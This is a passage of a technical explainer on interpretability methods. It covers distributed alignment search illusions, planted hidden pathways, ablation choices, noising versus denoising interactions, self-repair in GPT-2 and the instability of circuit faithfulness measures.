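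Distributed alignment search (DAS) can succeed by creating an effect that the model never produces on its own, much as a trained probe can do well by detecting only a correlate of the property being studied.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates the problem with a network that copies its input x. In a version of that example with one sign changed, the three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The output is therefore (0 × x) + (2 × 0) + (1 × x) = x. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

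Now suppose that DAS finds the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which has nothing to do with unit 3. We patch from a source with x = 5 into a target with x = 1:

- The source activation is (5, 0, 5), with a component along v of about 3.54.
- The target activation is (1, 0, 1), with a component of about 0.71.
- The difference is 2.83, and 2.83 × v = (2, 2, 0).
- The patched activation is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
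- The output is (0 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5.

The output is exactly what the hypothesis predicts, for this pair of inputs and every other pair. But unit 1 never affects the output, and unit 2 is always 0 in ordinary runs, so patching either one alone would change nothing. Patching along the direction that combines them works because unit 1 differs between the two inputs and unit 2 can affect the output. The paper calls unit 1's direction causally disconnected and unit 2's direction dormant.

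The researchers then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained DAS to find a direction for the position of the repeated name, at the last token of IOI sentences. They searched once inside the feed-forward layer of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after it. To test for the illusion, they removed from each direction the part that the next computation ignores:

| Patched activation | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
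|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward layer, direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward layer, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction above 100% means the model now tends to prefer the other name. In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects, and the S-Inhibition heads write to the direction that DAS found. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and patching the whole layer produces no reduction. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect when the researchers gave the feed-forward layer random weights, which suggests the result depends more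 on the layer's position in the model than on what the layer has learned.

The paper gives a reason to expect such directions in many layers. A feed-forward layer that plays no part in a task still receives the residual stream, so its activations carry the relevant information. The layer is also typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so many of its directions have no effect on its output, while others can write almost any vector to the residual stream. DAS can combine a direction of each kind. Patching the residual stream is safer because all information from earlier components passes through it, so none can bypass the patch.

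The researchers found a stronger form of the pattern when GPT-2 XL recalled facts. For individual pairs of facts, patching along a DAS direction in a feed-forward layer often changed the answer from one fact to the other, although patching the whole layer had almost no effect. A permanent edit to the layer's weights could produce the same change. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't appear to store them.

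### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may well contain an ignored part too. Several of them had developed DAS, and Geiger is also an author of the paper they are replying to.

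They apply the test to unit 3 of the copying network, the only unit that carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that the output weights map to zero, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the full direction from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5. Patching along the remainder alone gives 1.8, which makes only a fifth of the change, so the test would wrongly reject unit 3's direction.

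This result depends on leaving the remainder at its original length, which is less than 1. If we rescale it to length 1 before patching, the output is 5 again, so the footnote in which Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make matters worse appears to be mistaken. But rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network, because the misleading direction then passes too. With a single output, the output weights ignore all but one direction, so every remainder becomes the same after rescaling. The test can be more informative in a real feed-forward layer, which writes to hundreds of dimensions.

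Their objections to the experiments are stronger. An accuracy of 4.2% looks more like a failed search than a misleading success, and they report around 85% in their earlier work on another model. The logit difference can also fall a lot without changing the model's answer. For example, it halves if the probabilities of two names move from 50.5% and 49.5% to 50.25% and 49.75%. In the factual experiments, the researchers trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so DAS could succeed by learning to output one particular answer.

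When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they obtained nearly the same accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer, so the two groups disagree only about how to describe the results. The low accuracy in the feed-forward layer weakens the claim that DAS would have misled anyone in this case, but it doesn't explain why patching a single direction there removes almost half of the logit difference when patching the whole layer has no such effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also points out that several components contribute to the answer in this task, so patching one of them would rarely flip it. Neither paper could establish how often interventions succeed through hidden pathways, because nobody knew which successes in a real model were genuine.

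### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to existing models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B on two tasks. In the gender task, the model continues sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is".

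A planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a feed-forward layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore 0 on all of them, and the model answers exactly as before. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit switches on and can change the answer.

Each altered model has 24 such units, which affect the output in one of four ways. Some write to it directly, some push one existing neuron outside its usual range, and some push 64 existing neurons outside their usual ranges. The rest spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each within its usual range, so that only the combination is unusual.

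Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including some without planted pathways. They used ordinary patches, mean-difference vectors of various strengths and several versions of DAS. For every successful intervention, they switched the planted units off and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

An obvious way to find these cases is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. On the gender task, two such distances gave AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, all below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the misleading interventions usually produced activations closer to natural ones than the other interventions did. Neither distance had an AUROC above 0.62 on either task. A third, Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the activation's entries vary together, did better in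 some settings and worse than chance in others.

Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. If so, the below-chance scores may partly reflect how sensitive they made the pathways, and natural hidden pathways might behave differently. The result still shows that a researcher can't validate an intervention by checking that the altered activation looks normal.

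### Testing the later computation

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. On natural prompts, record the range of values that each later feed-forward neuron takes for each answer.
2. Perform the intervention and note the model's answer.
3. Run it again, but force every later neuron to stay within its natural range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, and divide it by the typical logit difference on natural prompts.

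Suppose an intervention produces a logit difference of 4 in favour of "she", clamping the later neurons reduces it to 1, and the typical natural difference is 3. The score is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so unusual neuron activity added as much to the logit difference as a natural prompt typically produces. If the divergence does not affect the later computation, clamping changes nothing and the score is 0.

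For pathways that drive individual units outside their natural range, the test's AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 in all four models. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check, because the test looks for exactly the kind of activity they planted. For the simplest pathways, clamping nearly amounts to switching the planted units off. The pathways that keep every neuron in range are more revealing. Liu and Chen also tried a second version of the test on them, which first moves each later layer's activation toward similar natural activations. These are the AUROCs:

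| Model | Task | Distance from natural activations | Clamping | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
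| Qwen2.5 7B | Agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping alone works well in only one of the eight cases. The second version helps considerably in the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but no method reliably detects the pathways on Qwen's gender task. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it would miss any pathway through attention.

Training can also easily find a shortcut through the planted pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with pathways that drive units out of range. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of its successes got most of their support from those pathways. On the agreement task, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen.

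In another test, DAS could not use the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. This restriction should have removed most of the genuine signal. On the gender task, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of prompts, mostly through planted pathways. A researcher who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the model stores gender in a second place.

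### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what an intervention can do when a shortcut exists, but not how often shortcuts exist. Liu and Chen therefore also applied the clamping test to the original models and counted successes with a score above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patching and DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. When Liu and Chen excluded only one or four of the main directions, about 30% of its successes on the agreement task scored above 1 (49 of 154, and 47 of 155). On the gender task, the share was 12% to 14%. All of these cases occurred at the final token. Restricted DAS succeeded much more often in Pythia 6.9B, but none of its 2,232 successes with one direction excluded scored above 1. The genuine signal in Pythia probably extends beyond the excluded direction.

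Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because nobody can switch off a natural pathway to check. Clamping can also exaggerate the effect if later layers respond to the clamped values. Still, a researcher should examine these cases before claiming that Qwen uses the direction in question.

The low rates for ordinary interventions are reassuring only about pathways that push individual units outside their range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual units left their range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range.

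The low rates don't settle the earlier dispute either. Liu and Chen intervened only on the residual stream, whereas the illusion described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* was inside a feed-forward layer. That paper had already recommended the residual stream as the safer place to intervene. The results fit Wu and colleagues' view that ordinary interventions rarely go wrong in this way, but they also confirm that DAS will use a shortcut when one is available.

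### Remedies

The simplest remedy is resampling, which takes every replacement value from the model's activations on a real prompt. This avoids the extreme values that zeroing activations or adding noise can produce, but the new value may still be inconsistent with the rest of the activations.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses resampling to test a whole hypothesis about which components matter and what information each one carries. Researchers replace each activation with its value from another prompt that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, if the S-Inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name, we can replace their outputs with outputs from any other sentence where the repeated name is in the same position, and the logit difference should hardly change. If it falls sharply, the hypothesis is incomplete.

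Liu and Chen describe causal scrubbing as a way to keep tests on-distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among the methods that deliberately introduce divergence. Both are partly right, because each replacement value is natural, but values from different sentences may never occur together, as in the disc example. A collapse in performance could therefore come from the unnatural combination rather than from an error in the hypothesis.

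Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson define it as

a* = the value a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a

where the loss measures the difference from the intact model's predictions. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better. The average loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the individual values, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them. Any extra damage from zero, mean or random values must therefore come from spoofing rather than deletion.

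On IOI, this extra damage was large. For the median head or feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small, replacing the output with the optimal constant caused 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using a value from a random prompt and 33% as much as using the mean. The optimal constant's ranking of components was also closer to the ranking from counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero. Most of a component's apparent importance under zero ablation may therefore be an effect of inserting the zero.

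But the best constant needn't be a natural activation. It can't imitate a component as the misleading DAS direction imitated unit 3, because it can't carry information about the prompt. It could still improve average performance by pushing the model toward answers that are common in the task, which would make the component look less important than it is. Finding the best constant also requires training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains a separate constant for each component, starting from the mean, for up to 1,000 steps.

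Penalties during DAS training address the shortcuts more directly. Grant and colleagues add a term that keeps the patched activation ĥ close to h*, the average of natural activations with the property values that the patch is supposed to produce:

penalty = ½|ĥ − h*|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In a language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting transformation also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Liu and Chen's results support that warning, since many of their interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism produced activations close to natural ones.

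Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers. They tested this in GPT-2 on the gender task, with planted pathways that drive units out of range. The penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had mostly switched to the model's own mechanism. But the penalty helped only when DAS could use that mechanism. In restricted DAS, it made successes rarer, and 92% to 100% of those that remained still depended mainly on the planted pathways. Liu and Chen have not tested the penalty on the larger models, and they advise against trusting results from restricted DAS even with the penalty.

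## Why the effect of patching one component depends on the others

Even a patch that uses only natural activations and avoids every hidden pathway can mislead, because the effect of one component depends on the state of the rest of the model. Researchers can patch in two directions. Noising puts an activation from the counterfactual run into the clean run to test whether the model still gives the right answer. Denoising puts an activation from the clean run into the counterfactual run to test whether this restores the right answer. The IOI patches in the TransformerLens notebook were denoising patches.

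### Two logic gates

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to show that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. Suppose the output depends on two inputs, M (the component we patch) and B (everything else). Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is.

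| Run | M | B | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with M noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, with M denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the AND gate, noising M lowers the output from 1 to 0, while denoising M leaves it at 0. In the OR gate, noising M has no effect, while denoising M raises the output from 0 to 1. A researcher who used only noising would overlook M in the OR gate, and one who used only denoising would overlook it in the AND gate.

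### Splitting the effect into two parts

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a simple relation between the two measurements. It involves three quantities:

- The natural indirect effect, NIE, is the clean output minus the noised output. It measures how much M matters when everything else is in its clean state.
- The pure indirect effect, PIE, is the denoised output minus the counterfactual output. It measures how much M matters when everything else is in its counterfactual state.
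- The interaction, INT, is the clean output minus the denoised output, minus the noised output, plus the counterfactual output. It measures how much the effect of M changes between those two settings.

Adding the second and third definitions cancels the denoised and counterfactual outputs, which leaves

NIE = PIE + INT

For the AND gate, INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1. For the OR gate, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the equation becomes 0 = 1 − 1. If the output were M + B, INT would be 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and both directions would give an effect of 1.

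Denoising depends on context as much as noising does, but it holds the rest of the model in a different state. The word "pure" is therefore misleading, because denoising does not isolate the component's own contribution. Some authors instead call the denoising quantity the "natural indirect effect".

### Why transformers produce interactions

In a transformer, the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past each component (a skip connection). This output acts as B, and later layers read the sum of B and the component's own output, M. If later layers only multiplied this sum by a matrix, the effects of patching M and B would add up and INT would be zero. But a single feed-forward neuron that computes max(0, M + B − 1) is an AND gate for inputs of 0 and 1. The final normalisation is also nonlinear, so even heads in the last layer can interact.

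Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction (INT) depends on how far the component's activation moves between the two prompts, how far the rest of the residual stream moves, and how curved the later computation is between those points. INT is zero if the component's activation or the rest of the residual stream stays the same, or if their effects on the output are additive.

To see how much this matters, they ranked all the attention heads in several models by each measure and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical.

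| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

These correlations weight all heads equally, so some of the disagreement may come from heads with tiny effects, whose order matters little. Disagreement can also occur when the prompts are worded similarly. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.513 on a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, although the counterfactual prompt changes only the last two digits of the starting year.

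Using very similar prompts can also hide relevant heads. When the counterfactual prompt swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so the experiment can miss heads that detect the repetition. Noising with swapped names would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the counterfactual prompt has three unrelated names.

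### The IOI circuit measured in both directions

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has seven classes of heads. The table lists them roughly in the order they act, with measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues for one head from each class. The effects are changes in the logit difference, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the counterfactual version uses unrelated names.

| Class and number of heads | Role | Example | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
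|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, 2 | Copy a token's identity to the next position | 4.11 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Duplicate token, 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before | 3.0 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Induction, 4 | Detect the same repetition using the previous token heads | 5.5 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| S-Inhibition, 4 | Steer later heads away from "John" | 8.6 | 1.21 | −0.02 | 1.24 |
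| Name mover, 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it | 9.9 | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| Backup name mover, 8 | Contribute more after the name movers' removal | 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| Negative name mover, 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores | 10.7 | −1.25 | −1.61 | 0.37 |

The heads that detect the repetition behave like inputs to an AND gate. Restoring one of them in a run with no repeated name has almost no effect, because the heads that would use its signal also require other inputs that are still missing. The name movers behave more like inputs to an OR gate. Name mover 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest noising effect. Name mover 9.6 has a denoising effect of 1.09 but a noising effect of −0.47, so noising alone would suggest that it makes the model worse at the task.

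Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. Noising places all nine of the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising places only one of them there. Denoising does better on the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, ranking them between 4th and 12th, compared with 15th to 128th for noising.

### Backup heads

When removing all three name movers barely lowered the logit difference, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that had begun to affect the answer directly and selected the eight with the largest effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also reports that this removal lowered the logit difference only slightly, by 0.28 from an original 2.57.

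The label "backup" covers several kinds of behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, four of the eight heads closely resemble name movers even before the name movers are removed, two copy both names equally, and two favour the repeated name. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, the noising effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 changed from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four heads that resemble name movers had about the same effect as before, so they do similar work to the name movers but don't compensate for their loss.

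The negative name movers also contribute to the compensation. These heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism. *Conditional Co-Ablation* attributes the compensation to the eight backup heads and omits the negative heads' contribution.

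### Removing more heads can do less damage

If effects depend on context, the effect of removing a group can't be calculated by adding up the effects of its members. In an example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with their counterfactual values lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75.

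Only attention heads can move information between positions, so replacing all of them should leave the model with no preference between "Mary" and "John". Replacing them all lowers the logit difference by 3.68, which fits this, since the usual difference is about 3.56. Replacing only the heads in the circuit lowers it by 4.75, which makes the model prefer the wrong name. The results differ because replacing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been replaced.

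Such effects also make it harder to test whether a circuit is complete. If two identical circuits feed an OR gate, either can reproduce the behaviour alone, so a researcher who finds one may think it is the whole circuit. To check for missing parts, Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small discrepancies. A search that added heads one at a time, looking for the largest discrepancy, found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit, though closely studied, is therefore missing parts that matter under some conditions.

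Testing pairs of components helps but can't reveal every interaction. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an output of 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output unless the third is also known. Some standard measures of pairwise interaction give zero for every pair in this example. Others give nonzero scores that misrepresent the three-way interaction as one between two inputs.

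Pairs of components also interact outside IOI. In the task about years, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the second and third feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small. Removing only the second lowered the score by 0.37, and removing only the third lowered it by 0.52. Removing both lowered it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum of the separate effects, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

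### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suggested that training with dropout had made GPT-2 able to keep working when a component fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it could still contribute to it in GPT-2.

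One study used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as the sport that a particular athlete plays. For each layer, it compared the layer's direct effect on the top token's score, calculated with the unembedding matrix, with the effect of ablating the layer. For most layers and prompts, ablation had the smaller effect, even though it can also disrupt later layers. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top token's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

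*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single heads, ordinary training text and several model families. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that is not lost when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the removal. A fixed correction, such as dividing every measured effect by the same number, would therefore not work.

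### Possible causes

The final normalisation causes part of the repair, even if no head or feed-forward layer responds to the removal. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and normalisation multiplies the rest by 1.02 after the removal. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

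Rushing and Nanda estimate that this compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but caution that the figure is rough. The choice of replacement also matters. They examined the tokens where one head in Pythia 160M had its largest direct effect. Replacing the head's output with values from other text changed the scale factor in the direction of repair on 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zeros did so on all of them.

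A few neurons supply much of the remaining repair. In Llama 7B, the most responsive of the final layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Many of these neurons had been working against the head before its removal. This is different from a backup, although ablation can give the same number for both. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit:

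- With a backup, a later head adds 0.7 only if the first head is missing. Removing the first head lowers the logit from 1 to 0.7.
- With a counterweight, a later layer always subtracts 70% of what the head adds. Removing the head lowers the logit from 0.3 to 0.

Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3 whether the model has a backup that partly replaces the head or a counterweight that partly cancels it. This drop understates what the head does when there is a backup, but it is the head's true net contribution when there is a counterweight. Denoising can distinguish the two cases if the counterfactual prompt doesn't activate the backup. Restoring the head then raises the logit by 1 in the model with the backup and by 0.3 in the model with the counterweight.

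*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is opposition that already exists in the undisturbed model. On IOI, all seven heads that followed its proposed pattern were counterweights. The negative name movers depend on the S-Inhibition heads, and replacing just head 8.6 halves their effect. They may therefore oppose the name movers strongly in the clean run and only weakly in the counterfactual run, which would make the interaction negative. This could explain the large interaction of head 9.9, which seems to conflict with the paper's argument because a counterweight that always subtracts the same proportion produces no interaction.

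Another explanation is that each layer corrects whatever error earlier layers have left in the prediction. If an early head fails to copy "Mary", a later head that can copy it will do so. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this. Backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, and they also do so on IOI when given the input that the name movers normally get. But induction and previous token heads don't seem to have replacements, so the explanation can't apply to every kind of head.

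Newer models may contain more opposition between layers than GPT-2. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output during ordinary runs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, with GPT-2 one of the two exceptions. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes added part of it back. They leave open whether this has the same cause as self-repair, because removing a whole layer's output creates a state that the model never encounters in normal use.

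### Why compiled models are an easy test

Researchers often test methods for finding circuits on models whose mechanism they know in advance. The tool Tracr produces such models by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these compiled programs from the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Even in the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

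The reason is that Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can therefore interact with the rest of the model only if some later operation combines its output with something else that differs between the two prompts. Programs written by people also rarely compute the same thing twice, so the models usually have no backup components to compensate for a patched one.

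A method that scores components one at a time can do very well on compiled models and still miss the name movers in GPT-2. If a method can't find a mechanism in a compiled model, it is unlikely to find one in a trained model, but success is much weaker evidence that it will work there. Benchmarks would be harder and more realistic if they included programs with deliberate redundancy and components that counteract each other.

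### What zero and large effects show

| | Effect near zero | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | The rest of the model can produce the answer without this component's clean value | The model needs this component's clean value, even with everything else intact |
| Denoising | Restoring this component alone is not enough | Restoring this component alone is enough |

None of these results measures a component's importance in general. Noising a component that normally contributes most to the behaviour can have almost no effect if another component can replace it. Denoising an indispensable component can have almost no effect if it works only in combination with another. If both effects are near zero, the component may still matter as part of a larger group, or it may handle something that the two prompts have in common. For example, patching between two IOI sentences doesn't reveal heads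 that recognise that the next word should be a name, because the next word should be a name in both.

A component can have a large denoising effect without having computed the answer by itself, because its clean activation includes the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring back "Prize", but only because the head had already copied "Nobel" in the clean run. Noising the head would show that it is necessary too.

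Researchers who have already done one kind of patch can do the other with one more run per component, and the difference between the two effects is the interaction. A large positive value suggests that the component depends on others, and a large negative one suggests redundancy or opposition, though neither shows which other components are involved. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives a way to look for backups to a suspected main group of heads. Researchers measure every other head's effect with the group present and again with it removed, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This avoids searching all possible sets of heads but requires a good guess about the main group.

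Averages can also hide strong effects on individual prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect.

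## Tests in which rival explanations pass equally well

Patching components one at a time gives a list of separate effects, which an explanation has to fit together. Researchers mainly use two kinds of test to check whether a proposed explanation works as a whole.

In a faithfulness test, they ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For IOI, the usual score is

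faithfulness = LD(everything outside the circuit ablated) / LD(full model)

Wang and colleagues obtained 87% for their circuit.

An interchange test starts from a proposed algorithm, such as one for IOI that stores the order of the names in a variable and uses it to choose the answer. Researchers exchange the part of the activations that should hold this variable between two runs, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), and check whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind this test, in which an algorithm describes a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

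### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. When they varied the method on the IOI circuit, faithfulness scores were higher if they ablated single connections instead of whole heads. Scores were lower if the replacement values came from another prompt instead of an average, and lower again if the ablation covered every token position instead of leaving out those where the circuit is supposed to act.

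Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. The version of the test that best matches their description gave a median faithfulness well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Other versions of the test give lower scores. The drop of 1.44 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured after replacing every head outside the circuit corresponds to a faithfulness of roughly 60%.

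A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit does not match the model on many prompts.

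Some of these differences arise because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with a compiled model that calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection carries the position of each token to an attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this signal with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary, but setting the signal to zero breaks the model. The two ablations therefore give different "correct" circuits, even though we know the model's program completely.

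An earlier benchmark used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. The three search algorithms it graded ablated components by substituting values from other prompts, and none fully recovered that circuit. All three could perfectly recover the circuit that matches their own kind of ablation. Similarly, zero ablation is suitable on IOI for finding the mechanism that makes the model predict a name as the next word.

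### Resampled data and changed settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether an automatic search finds the same circuit twice. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks, including IOI. For each, they made 100 datasets by randomly drawing prompts from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each new dataset. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

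The average index was 0.56. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, or about 89 shared connections, for calling a circuit stable.

Part of this variation comes from the model itself. When connections in GPT-2 small were patched exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. With the faster approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation exceeded the average in many cases.

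Changing the settings of the search could have a larger effect than changing the data. On the task about years, the search in the instruction-tuned Llama model found a circuit of 28 connections with one setting and 10 with another, and the two circuits shared only three connections. Yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so their error rates give almost no reason to prefer either. On IOI, two circuits shared only one connection, but this is less revealing because both disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation.

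Unstable results don't prove that several circuits are equally good. More data or better approximations might make the searches agree. The index also counts every connection equally, so a stable core could be hidden among connections that hardly matter. To find out whether rival circuits remain when measurement is perfect, researchers need networks small enough that they can check every possible circuit.

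### Counting the explanations of a small network

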